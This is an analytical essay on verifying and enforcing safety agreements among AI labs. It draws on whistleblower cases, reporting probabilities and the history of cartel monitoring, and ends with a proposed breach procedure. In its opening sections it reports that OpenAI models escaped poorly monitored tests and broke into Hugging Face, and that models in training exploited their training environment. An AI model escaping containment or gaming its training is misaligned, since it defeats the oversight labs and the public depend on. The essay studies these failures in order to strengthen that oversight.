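How fast a secret reaches the press seems to depend a lot on how many people hear it. Siddiqui notes that when Altman made remarks about a joint pause at a September staff meeting, Bloomberg published them the same week. If he had announced there that OpenAI was about to break an agreement, its rivals would probably have known within days.

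The internal warnings that OpenAI's executives dismissed took much longer to become public. Two employees had e-mailed them that the newest models lacked proper monitoring during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on schedule. The *New York Times* reported the messages months after the e-mails were sent and ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped. The Straits Times reprinted the report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) dates the first signs of trouble to about two months before OpenAI's admission, when models in training learned to exploit their training environment.

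If an agreement had required labs to monitor their internal tests, these e-mails would have been strong evidence of a breach, because employees wrote them at the time to people who could have fixed the problem, not to win an argument afterwards. But they became public too late for a rival to do anything about the break-in.

Outsiders exposed more of that summer's incidents than insiders did. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Koch and two co-authors (2026) add in a commentary, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that OpenAI kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Victims have every reason to investigate and complain, but a secret training run on a lab's own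 chips has no victim to notice it.

### Resignations and open letters

Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes the charge that the companies are "gambling with our lives". A month later David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that the company's trial-and-error approach guarantees periodic failures.

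Both men were well placed to judge, but their charges were general, so a rival could not have used either resignation to prove that a particular lab had crossed a particular limit. Robinson's tenure matters more for verification. After three and a half years, he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A company with such short tenures must have many former staff, and some of them left recently enough to know its current plans.

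The staff letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, gathered 1,134 signatures by the end of its first day. It would not have exposed a breach either, because the signatories described a risk common to all the labs and accused none of them. The Decoder points out that they did not all want the same thing, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause. Rivals could learn from the letter that the other labs employed many people who cared about pacing and might object if their employer cheated.

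However, 267 of those first signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, even though the statement was very safe to sign. Some of the labs' own leaders had signed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. Some people may simply have disliked publicity. Still, if so many preferred anonymity when their bosses approved, probably few would volunteer to report a breach that their bosses wanted to hide.

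### OpenAI's exit agreements

An earlier dispute shows how a lab can keep even its former staff quiet. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, though he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed, which helps explain why outsiders took so long to hear of it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered little protection. OpenAI then told current and former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whatever they had signed.

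That June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that they gave few details, although people bound by such agreements could hardly have given many.

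The exit agreements would have silenced the people most likely to report that a lab had broken a promise to slow down, namely those who had resigned over it, although the agreements themselves would not have broken the promise. Labs that sign a safety agreement should therefore show each other their exit terms as well.

### Suppliers, contractors and investors

Unlike chipmakers and cloud providers, companies that supply training data know what a lab wants its next model to do. When Meta bought 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI in June 2025, Google and OpenAI pulled back from Scale, and Reuters reported that Google feared exposing its plans to a competitor. According to *Inside OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*, OpenAI has asked contractors to upload real work from their previous jobs, with confidential details removed, to test its agents.

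Labs place large orders for practice tasks with contractors before starting the reinforcement learning that uses them, so contractors may be the only insiders who can warn rivals early. If labs had agreed not to train models to do AI research, for instance, a sudden order for thousands of graded research problems would look suspicious. But a lab could say it wanted the problems for testing, and contractors cannot see how many chips it then uses.

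Microsoft and Nvidia have both invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor in two labs might notice that one lab's computing costs kept rising after it announced a pause. But the investor would have to wait for the next quarter's figures, and because it owns part of the lab, it would lose money by telling anyone.

### What the law lets insiders report

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to investigate the company's confidentiality agreements. Their letter became public because *The Washington Post* obtained it. A report to a regulator is normally confidential, so rival labs don't learn of it until the regulator acts.

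The law also protects only reports on certain subjects, and one company breaking a promise to another is not obviously among them. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law, but not to someone who tells a competitor or a journalist that a lab has broken a contract.

Under California's SB 53, an employee can report a violation of the act or a catastrophic danger, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The act's own protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this restriction to late amendments. A pretraining researcher who saw a forbidden training run would probably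 fall outside these protections.

Anyone drafting an agreement may be able to get around this. If the labs wrote their promises into the safety frameworks that SB 53 makes them follow, and agreed not to edit them quietly later, a breach would also violate state law. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports such a violation to the authorities, so it would probably cover the pretraining researcher too.

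The European Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. EU rules against retaliation have covered such reports since August 2026. The channel and these rules help with promises that overlap with the Act, such as reporting serious incidents, but the AI Office has no mandate to enforce a limit on pretraining loss that labs set privately.

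The main federal proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover more. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. A worker who reasonably believed that a secret training run was dangerous could report it without having to show that the agreement was legally binding. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, with contractors now included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) also has a section on retaliation.

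None of these had become law by the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported then that senators might not introduce a joint AI safety bill before the November election. In a letter to Senate leaders that month, ARI (2026) and other groups cited whistleblowers' accounts as a reason to act, but did not include whistleblower protection in their minimum demands.

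### How many people must know

Suppose a lab breaks an agreement and 200 people know. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all stay silent is 0.995^200, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one report is about 63 per cent. If only 20 people know, the chance of a report is about 10 per cent.

If 200 people know about the secret work, the chance of a report comes to about 8 per cent a month, enough to deter the patient lab in the earlier example, which needed 5 per cent. If 20 people know, it is less than 1 per cent a month. Neither figure is enough if six months of secret work would win a decisive lead, because the lab would go unreported for those six months 61 per cent of the time with 200 people and 95 per cent of the time with 20.

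The calculation is too optimistic, because colleagues don't decide independently. They have the same managers, hold shares in the same company and hear the same stories about what happened to the last person who spoke. Suppose that in one lab out of ten the staff feel safe and each has a 4.1 per cent chance of reporting, while in the other nine each has a 0.1 per cent chance. The average is still 0.5 per cent, but the average chance that at least one of a lab's 200 staff reports falls from 63 to 26 per cent, because the extra willingness is concentrated in a lab where somebody would probably have reported anyway. In the extreme case, where either all 200 would report or none would, the chance of a report is the same as with one person.

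Once somebody has spoken out, their example may lead colleagues to come forward and confirm the story, but this influence does nothing to produce the first report.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how one decision can affect whether many people are willing to speak out. The dismissals came two days after the company signed the White House Accord, which promised outside evaluators. One of the researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Another, Mikita Balesni, was working with other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that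 the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was punishing carelessness or candour. But two of the three had jobs that involved passing information to other organisations, which any safety agreement would need somebody to do. Their successors will be more cautious either way, and the three said the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

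Labs can also limit how many employees know about a project. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had tightened its internal secrecy, and that while it was developing o1, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. Such secrecy protects labs from spies, and a safety agreement with strict security standards would encourage more of it. That would make the agreement's other terms harder to enforce, because fewer employees would know enough to report a violation.

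AI-run research could much further reduce the number of people who know about a secret project. If AI agents did nine tenths of the work on a project that once needed 200 people, only 20 people would be needed, and the yearly chance of a report would fall from 63 to 10 per cent. The agents won't resign and join a competitor, and the lab controls whom they can write to.

### A secret that tens of thousands kept

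The figure of 0.5 per cent is invented, and real secrets have lasted longer than it implies. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. Executives told the staff that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from *The New York Times*. If 400 people knew and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it each year, the first report should have taken about six months on average, but it took 15 months. That is only one case, and staff may have thought the matter too minor to risk their jobs over.

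The Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger, and it violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The treaty provided for no inspections, and within about two years the government had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to develop the weapons the treaty banned. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme, and most knew little beyond their own task. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they had no senior insider's account until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

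Suppose that only 1,000 people knew enough to expose the programme. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in any given year, 15 years without a report would have been practically impossible. For silence that long to have had even a 50 per cent chance, each person's chance of reporting must have been at most about 1 in 22,000 a year. Soviet scientists could not freely leave the country and faced prison or worse for talking. A Californian company could never enforce anything like this, but a lab racing for a decisive lead would need silence for only months.

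Shares and loyalty may be strong enough to keep employees from reporting a breach. An employee with $5 million in shares who expects news of a breach to cut the share price by a tenth would expect to lose $500,000 by reporting it, and probably their job as well. Many staff also believe that their own lab is the most careful, and might think a breach was justified if it kept a more reckless competitor from winning.

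### Deciding what a report is worth

Some reports will be false. A dismissed employee may want revenge, and a recruit may tell a new employer what it wants to hear. Honest people also make mistakes, especially in a secretive lab, where an engineer might see a large training run but not the exemption that allowed it. It can be impossible to establish either side's motives. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

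A report, like any other alarm, should therefore lead to an inspection rather than a punishment. Useful reports include details that can be checked, such as a date, a data centre or a model's internal name. An auditor with the lab's chip records could test such a claim quickly, whereas rivals without an auditor would have only the employee's word against the lab's.

The labs can make such reports more likely without waiting for Congress. Each could promise, in a contract its staff can enforce, not to sue or dismiss anyone who confidentially reports a suspected breach to the common auditor, and not to withhold that person's shares. Competition authorities go further and reward companies that inform on their own cartels. The labs would also have to give all their staff the full terms of the agreement, since an engineer who doesn't know the limit cannot tell that a training run has exceeded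 it.

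## How illegal cartels detect and punish cheating without courts

Once an auditor credibly reports a breach, the labs need to know how to respond. Cartels, groups of competitors that agree to raise prices or share out a market, have long had to solve this problem. Each member gains by cheating while the others comply, and members can't sue one another because courts do not enforce illegal contracts. Although cartels harm the public and a safety agreement is meant to protect it, the temptation to cheat is much the same, and some cartels have controlled it for decades.

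### Secret price cuts

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that a cartel's main difficulty is finding out who is cheating. He had in mind a sequence like this:

1. The members agree on a price well above what competition would allow.
2. One member secretly offers a discount to a large customer. The extra sales earn it more than the discount costs, as long as the others stick to the agreed price.
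3. The others cannot see the discount. The customer may tell them about it to get a better offer, but customers also invent discounts for that purpose.
4. The others lose business. Some customers always move, so each member has to judge whether it has lost more of them than chance would explain.
5. Once the others are convinced, they match the discount and the cheat loses its advantage.

If each discount has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered by a rival, 100 discounts give a 63 per cent chance that at least one is discovered, and 1,000 make it nearly certain. A cartel member that cheats therefore does best by offering discounts to a few large customers.

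Cartel members can detect more cheating by sharing their sales figures. Suppose ten sellers share 100 customers, nine in ten of whom normally return to the same seller. By Stigler's calculation, a cheat could take a few customers from each rival and raise its sales by about 50 per cent without giving any single rival good reason to suspect it. If the nine rivals pooled their figures, the cheat could gain only about 29 per cent before they noticed. However, one of the rivals sharing figures may also be cheating.

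Stigler thought the best protection against cheating was usually to fix each member's share of the market, inspect everyone's output and redistribute any gains in share. A member that has to hand back what it wins has no reason to offer discounts. He expected a cartel with weak detection to set its price only slightly above the competitive level, so that members would gain little by cheating. Labs could similarly start with a mild limit and tighten it as verification improved.

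### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel that has to police itself while demand fluctuates. Their mechanism works as follows:

1. Each member agrees to limit its output. It knows its own output and the market price, but not what the others produce.
2. The price falls if a member secretly overproduces, but it also falls if customers happen to want less.
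3. The members can't tell these causes apart, so they choose a trigger price. They keep to their limits while the market price stays above it.
4. If the price drops below the trigger, all of them compete freely for a fixed time, whoever was at fault, and then return to their limits.

In this model nobody actually cheats, and weak demand causes all the price wars. The members still have to fight them, because cheating would become profitable if they forgave a low price whenever they believed weak demand had caused it.

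A lower trigger price starts fewer price wars by mistake, but each war must then be more costly to deter cheating. Suppose the price is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and averages 100 when everyone is honest and 95 when one member cheats. A trigger of 85 starts a war in 6.7 per cent of honest months and 15.9 per cent of months with cheating. A trigger of 80 starts one in 2.3 per cent of honest months and 6.7 per cent of months with cheating. With the lower trigger, cheating raises the chance of a war by 4.4 percentage points instead of 9.2, so each war has to be about twice as costly to deter it. Honest members still lose nearly 30 per cent less overall because they suffer about a third as many wars.

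A cartel might therefore prefer rare, long price wars. Labs should be careful about copying this, because they would race each other during a long suspension of a safety agreement, and one lab might win before the suspension ended.

### What real cartels measured

*How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) reviewed about 20 cartel decisions by the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. The cartels monitored prices but considered it more important to monitor sales. The table summarises four cartels of this general kind and one, the Sugar Institute, that relied on rules of trade.

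| Cartel | Members | What they reported | Response to a member that exceeded its share or broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, from 1926 | Producers in Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar | Monthly output | A fine for each extra ton |
| Sugar Institute, 1927 to 1936 | Fourteen US cane refiners | Prices, terms of sale and late deliveries | Investigation, then sometimes imitation |
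| Organic peroxides, 1971 to 1999 | Akzo, Atofina and Peroxid-Chemie, later also Perorsa and Laporte | Detailed sales data | Compensation, or a transfer of customers |
| Citric acid, 1991 to 1995 | Haarmann & Reimer, Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), Jungbunzlauer, Hoffmann-La Roche and Cerestar | Monthly sales | Compulsory purchases from the others the next year |
| Lysine, early 1990s to 1995 | Ajinomoto, ADM, Kyowa, Sewon and Cheil | Monthly sales | Compulsory purchases from the others |

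*Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, monitored one another's sales. Each company reported its sales by phone or mail to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who prepared monthly scorecards for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less.

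Some members cheated on the figures. Cheil later told the European Commission that it had given the others misleading information. Ajinomoto, which kept the scorecard, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, equal to nearly 5 per cent of its quota for 1992. The compulsory purchases could not offset unreported sales. Even so, Harrington and Skrzypacz judge the agreement largely successful.

In the citric acid cartel, a Hoffmann-La Roche executive collected the figures and independent Swiss auditors checked them. At a meeting in November 1991, the members worked out that Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from ADM, and it seems to have done so. Each member's output stayed very close to the plan.

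Under the written terms of the steel agreement, a country paid a penalty of $4 into a common fund for each ton it produced above its quota and received $2 for each ton it fell short. But the agreement had no provision for a country that refused to pay.

### Why a member would report honestly

A company that must pay for selling too much has a reason to under-report its sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz point out that auditors have trouble catching this. Auditors can use invoices to confirm the sales a company reports, but no document can prove that it made no others.

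Their model uses total reported sales to discourage companies from hiding sales. Each company pays the others a fixed charge for every unit it reports selling, and the lower the reported total, the likelier the cartel is to collapse. A company that hides a sale therefore saves the charge but puts its future profits at risk. If everyone knew exactly how much customers had bought, false reports would be easy to detect because they would not add up to the right total, although the gap would not show who had lied.

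When demand varies, an honest low report can trigger a collapse that wastes some of the cartel's profits. The scheme therefore works only if demand doesn't vary too much. In a simple case where demand is equally likely to take any value in a range, five patient companies can sustain the scheme if the highest value is less than five thirds of the lowest.

The records of manufacturers and cloud providers supply a rough total of this kind for chips. If the labs together declare fewer chips than that total, somebody is hiding chips or has made a mistake. No such total exists for training runs or algorithmic discoveries.

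### An outside firm keeps the records

A cartel that sold organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics and rubber, lasted 29 years. The European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003) calls it the longest-lasting cartel the Commission had ever uncovered. From the end of 1993, its members used AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy that did not make chemicals. The firm organised their meetings and printed the agreed market shares on pink and red papers that nobody could take out of its offices. It also refunded travel expenses so that the members' accounts would show no trace of the meetings.

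AC-Treuhand also monitored detailed sales data, proposed market shares and mediated disputes, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003). If a member strayed from its share, the cartel arranged compensation or moved customers between members. The arrangement ended in 1999 after the members failed to agree on new quotas. Akzo confessed early the next year and paid nothing, while the other participants were fined a total of nearly €70 million. Of that total, AC-Treuhand was fined only €1,000, because the Commission had little precedent for fining a cartel's helper.

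The firm had done similar work for two cartels in heat stabilisers, which are additives for plastics. It collected sales data, offered to moderate when tensions arose and encouraged compromises. This time the Commission fined it €174,000 for each cartel, and the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015) that an outside firm can be liable for such services. An auditor would therefore want to know that a safety agreement was lawful before agreeing to police it.

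### The Sugar Institute's investigations

The refiners who founded the Sugar Institute in December 1927 owned nearly all the cane sugar refining capacity in the United States. Genesove and Mullin explain in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* that the Institute enforced rules of trade that made price cuts easier to see, but never fixed prices or quotas. Refiners had to announce their prices openly and treat all customers alike. The rules banned quantity discounts and long-term contracts, since either could disguise a price cut. A refiner might also invoice a favoured customer for "damaged" sugar that was actually good, so the Institute required refiners to report the amount, place, reason and price of every sale of damaged sugar.

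These rules kept refiners from accommodating some customers. When large buyers in Buffalo asked for delivery by barge, the Institute refused because barge freight could hide a discount. Still, the refiners' margins rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds when the Institute began.

Louis Placé, a vice-president of the refiner McCahan, took more than 500 pages of notes on the Institute's meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. They show how members handled suspicions of cheating. In March 1929 the refiner American accused its rival Federal of secretly cutting its price by loading barges without charge. The dispute depended on whether "free on board" included loading, much as OpenAI's dispute with its critics depended on the wording of its Preparedness Framework. At another meeting, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to show the refiner Godchaux selling to a banned broker.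 Placé examined it afterward and concluded that it was only part of Godchaux's bookkeeping, although he suspected that the broker would eventually get the sugar. The Institute then told all the refiners about the error.

Usually a refiner that the Institute caught cheating confessed, made excuses or blamed its broker, and then stopped, and nobody punished it further. If the breach continued, the others copied it, matching cheap freight or late deliveries with their own. They also objected to private retaliation. When Godchaux barred the Institute from auditing its stocks until another refiner, Colonial, gave up its own bad practices, the rest replied that Godchaux could retaliate against Colonial only openly.

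The refiners threatened to abandon the whole code only in the South, where members had broken many rules at once. By June 1929 an investigator was describing the code as "dead in the water" in Texas.

The refiners tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing the innocent, whereas members of Green and Porter's cartel punish the innocent to deter cheating. The refiners could be lenient because they had investigators and met every week, so they didn't have to guess from the market price whether someone had cheated.

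### How long cartels last and why they end

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reports that cartels last about five years on average across many studies. The average is misleading because durations cluster around two peaks, with many cartels collapsing quickly and others lasting much longer. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would be well below that average, provided the agreement survived its early months.

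Cheating only occasionally ends cartels. Levenstein and Suslow found that the bigger problems are new competitors and the need to adjust the agreement when conditions change. The organic peroxides cartel, for example, had survived for decades before the quota talks failed. A safety agreement might likewise collapse because its limit became pointless and the labs could not agree on a new one. That danger seems greater in AI than in chemicals, given how soon reinforcement learning made pretraining loss a poor guide to capability.

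A later study by Levenstein and Suslow, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that cartels with a compensation scheme were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against perceived cheating were more likely to collapse on their own, without intervention by competition authorities. Retaliation didn't necessarily cause these collapses, since members presumably retaliate more when an agreement is already in trouble. It is also hard to tell a price war that ends a cartel from one that restores discipline, as the two economists had noted in their earlier survey.

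Impatience also seems to make cartels less stable, as the repeated-game condition predicts, though the evidence is mixed about how to measure it. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) studied more than 500 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found more break-ups when real interest rates were high. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* found that market interest rates had no significant effect on how long cartels lasted, but that changes in how heavily individual companies discounted the future did. Under either finding, a lab that was running out of money would be a worrying party to a safety agreement.

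Nearly all of this evidence comes from cartels that were caught, a limitation Harrington (2006) acknowledges in *The Anatomy of a Cartel Price Path*. This could make cartels look either weaker or stronger than they are. Stigler thought that cartels which avoid ruinous price-cutting are less likely to come to light, so the known cases would be weaker than average. But long-lived cartels also give the authorities more time to find them. If the authorities had a 10 per cent chance of catching any cartel in any year, they would catch 10 per cent of those that would have lasted one year and 65 per cent of those that would have lasted ten. Cartels that keep scorecards and hire auditors also leave more evidence than those that rely on informal agreements, so careful monitoring may be less common than court records suggest.

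### What labs could borrow

The number of leading labs is not an obstacle by the standards of these cartels. The lysine and citric acid cartels each had five members, and the peroxide cartel never had more than five.

The cartels that set quotas also had a simple unit. A ton of citric acid is the same whoever makes it, so members could argue about the size of a quota without disputing what it measured. The closest equivalent for labs is compute. Dividing compute by purpose, as Dean and Larsen propose, is harder to check, and the sugar refiners' experience supports a crude rule that makes violations hard to disguise, even if it also prevents some harmless research.

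Monthly figures were frequent enough for the lysine cartel, and labs could report at least as often. Ajinomoto's double role is a good reason to have an outsider with no stake in any lab collect the figures. This would exclude Google, however much it knows about Anthropic's computing.

Labs could also adopt compensation for small excesses. A lab that used 5 per cent too much compute in one quarter could give up the same amount in the next, and no one would have to decide whether the excess was deliberate. This would be too lenient for larger excesses, because a lab would willingly give up compute later if the extra work brought a breakthrough now.

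Levenstein and Suslow found that successful cartels often separated policy from monitoring. Executives settled the main terms, and lower-level managers handled the figures and routine disputes. Similarly, if an AI lab's engineers could answer an auditor's question about a power reading before their chief executive heard of it, fewer mistakes would turn into public disputes.

### Where the comparison breaks down

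When a cartel member makes a secret sale, the customer knows about it and a rival loses an order. Even if an auditor cannot find the sale in the cheat's books, the other members still have their own lost business as evidence. A secret training run has no buyer and takes no customers away until the lab releases or uses the model, so rivals would lack the evidence on which Stigler's theory depends.

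Cheating may also give a lab a more lasting advantage than it gives a cartel member. Ajinomoto earned some extra money from its 3,500 hidden tons, and the next year's competition began much as before. A lab that cheats may gain knowledge it can use to build its next model. The auditor can order it to delete the forbidden model, but its researchers will remember what worked. Compensating rivals by giving them the model would spread the capability that the agreement was supposed to delay.

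When a cartel collapses, its members lose profits and their customers pay less. If a safety agreement collapsed, the labs would return to the race they had judged too dangerous. A threat to end the agreement is therefore less believable than a threat to end a cartel, and would do more harm if carried out.

Most of these cartels also sold commodities in industries that changed slowly. Stigler expected collusion to be harder when firms have no clear common policy to agree on, and he gave "directions of research" as an example of a hopelessly vague subject. A limit on AI-run research would be that kind of agreement.

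If their agreement were legal, labs could sign contracts, keep records and let auditors work openly, whereas AC-Treuhand's clients had to leave their papers in Zurich.

### A procedure for a suspected breach

A safety agreement could adopt the refiners' habit of investigating before punishing and add fixed deadlines, which a sugar cartel hardly needed. The steps below are a sketch with illustrative time limits.

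| Step | Evidence needed | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | One unexplained discrepancy, such as a missing report, an odd power reading or a detailed tip from staff | The auditor questions the lab in private | 3 days |
| Inspection | No answer, or an answer that the lab's records contradict | The auditor examines job logs and chips and interviews staff, while the lab halts the disputed work | 14 days |
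| Correction | Records or tests that establish a breach, without signs of intent | The lab ends the work, locks the model away and gives up an equal amount of compute; the other labs learn what happened | 7 days |
| Penalty | A breach that was deliberate or repeated, or a refusal of access, confirmed by a second evaluator | The lab loses a deposit and stops improving capabilities for a set time | 7 days |
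| Suspension | Proof that the lab is defying the penalty, or that the penalty cannot remove its lead | The other labs may set aside the term that it broke | 60 days, renewable |

Correction and penalty are alternatives, so a deliberate breach would lead to a penalty within 24 days of the first query. Drafters have to add those days to the detection lag. If rivals had ten weeks left before a secret programme became decisive, the procedure would take up about a third of that time. When a discrepancy is large enough to suggest such a programme, the auditor should skip the query and start with the inspection.

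A query is only a small burden on the lab, so the auditor can send one on weak evidence. Suppose a lab cheats in one month out of a hundred, and the auditor sends a query in 60 per cent of cheating months and 10 per cent of honest ones. The chance that a queried lab has cheated is then only about 6 per cent. If the inspection that follows finds a breach in 90 per cent of guilty cases and wrongly finds one in 1 per cent of innocent cases, a finding raises the chance of guilt to about 85 per cent. If a second evaluator upholds 90 per cent of correct findings and 5 per cent of mistaken ones, the chance rises to 99 per cent when a finding is upheld.

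Under these assumptions, the procedure catches nearly half of all cheating months. The earlier rule, which required two weak alarms at once, caught only 4 per cent. The figures assume that the evaluators make independent mistakes, which is optimistic because one badly kept log could mislead both.

The penalty should fall on the lab that cheats without releasing its rivals from their own limits. Labs could deposit money in advance, which would avoid the steel agreement's problem with members that refuse to pay. But money alone is unlikely to be enough, since a deposit of $1 billion would equal about nine days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. The main penalty has to be a pause in training. If the auditor catches half of all cheats, a lab that trained in secret for two months should stop for at least four, two to cancel its gain and two to offset the chance that it would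 not have been caught.

A lab that reports its own breach before any query could, like Akzo, face only a correction instead of the heavier penalty. The agreement should deny this leniency to a lab whose secret work has put it well ahead, or labs would cheat and confess once they had what they wanted. It should also limit how many breaches a lab can excuse as accidents. For example, a third correction within a year could count as a deliberate breach, whatever its cause.

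A panel that no lab employs could decide guilt, using the auditor's evidence. The other labs should not vote, since each gains if a competitor has to stop. They would choose only whether to suspend the broken term, and they would have to give notice first, as the sugar refiners expected of one another. Reports and inspections should continue during a suspension. Otherwise the labs would be unable to monitor one another while they were racing, and none would know whether it was safe to stop again after 60 days.

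## Dealing with developers outside the agreement

A procedure for handling breaches binds only the labs that signed. A developer that stays outside the agreement, or holdout, breaks no promise by carrying on, and it gains more from doing so when the members hold back. If four labs slow down, the fifth can win customers who want the newest model, hire researchers who are tired of waiting, and improve its odds of finishing first. It also benefits from the lower risk of disaster without slowing down itself. A lab may therefore sincerely want an agreement and still prefer to stay outside it.

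### When a coalition holds together

D'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry where a cartel sets the price and firms outside it sell as much as they like at that price. They found that the outsiders get a disproportionate share of the benefits because they receive the high price without restricting their sales.

A cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *(Un)stable vertical collusive agreements* explains that each firm has to allow for the effect of its own leaving or joining. A member that leaves can't count on the old price, because the cartel it leaves behind is smaller.

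If there are finitely many identical firms, a stable cartel always exists. One can form if firms join one at a time, starting from no members, until joining is no longer profitable. A firm that has just gained by joining has no reason to leave. The process must stop because the number of firms is finite, but it may stop with most of them still outside.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found that treaties without an outside enforcer can achieve little when many countries share a resource. Such treaties attract many signatories mainly when full cooperation would bring little benefit, and only a few when it would bring a lot.

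An example with five identical labs shows how this happens. A lab loses 4 by holding back, but its restraint makes a disaster less likely, which adds b to every lab's payoff, including its own. If k labs hold back, each member of the agreement gets kb − 4 and each outsider gets kb. When b is below 4, any member would do better by leaving, provided the others kept holding back. A member therefore stays only if its departure would make the agreement no better for the remaining members than having none, so that they would stop holding back too. This means the stable agreement is the smallest one that leaves its members better off than no agreement.

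| Value of one lab's restraint to each lab (b) | Stable number of members | Gain per lab if all five held back | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 4 | 2 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 2 | 11 | 40% |

In the third row, the three members get 0.5 each and the two outsiders get 4.5 each. As restraint becomes more valuable, fewer labs need to join for an agreement to be worthwhile, so more can stay out.

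The example understates the temptation because an outsider in it wins nothing by overtaking the members. But it is also too pessimistic, because a lab that is afraid enough of its own models gains by holding back once the others do, as in the assurance game. Five such labs could form a stable coalition. Real labs also differ in strength, so an agreement can probably survive without the fifth-best lab but not without the best one.

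### Who has stayed out of what

The table shows where the main developers stood on three voluntary arrangements. The EU code of practice sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose work includes coordinating risk management among its members.

| Developer | EU code of practice, summer 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, April 2026 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
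|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Signed | Members | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Member | Signed |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Not a member | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Members | Attended but did not sign |
| Leading Chinese labs | Did not sign | Not members | Did not sign |

Meta refused to sign the EU code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. xAI accepted the chapter on safety and security but objected to the others, especially the one on copyright. The Act still applies to both companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine any provider of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whether or not it signed the code.

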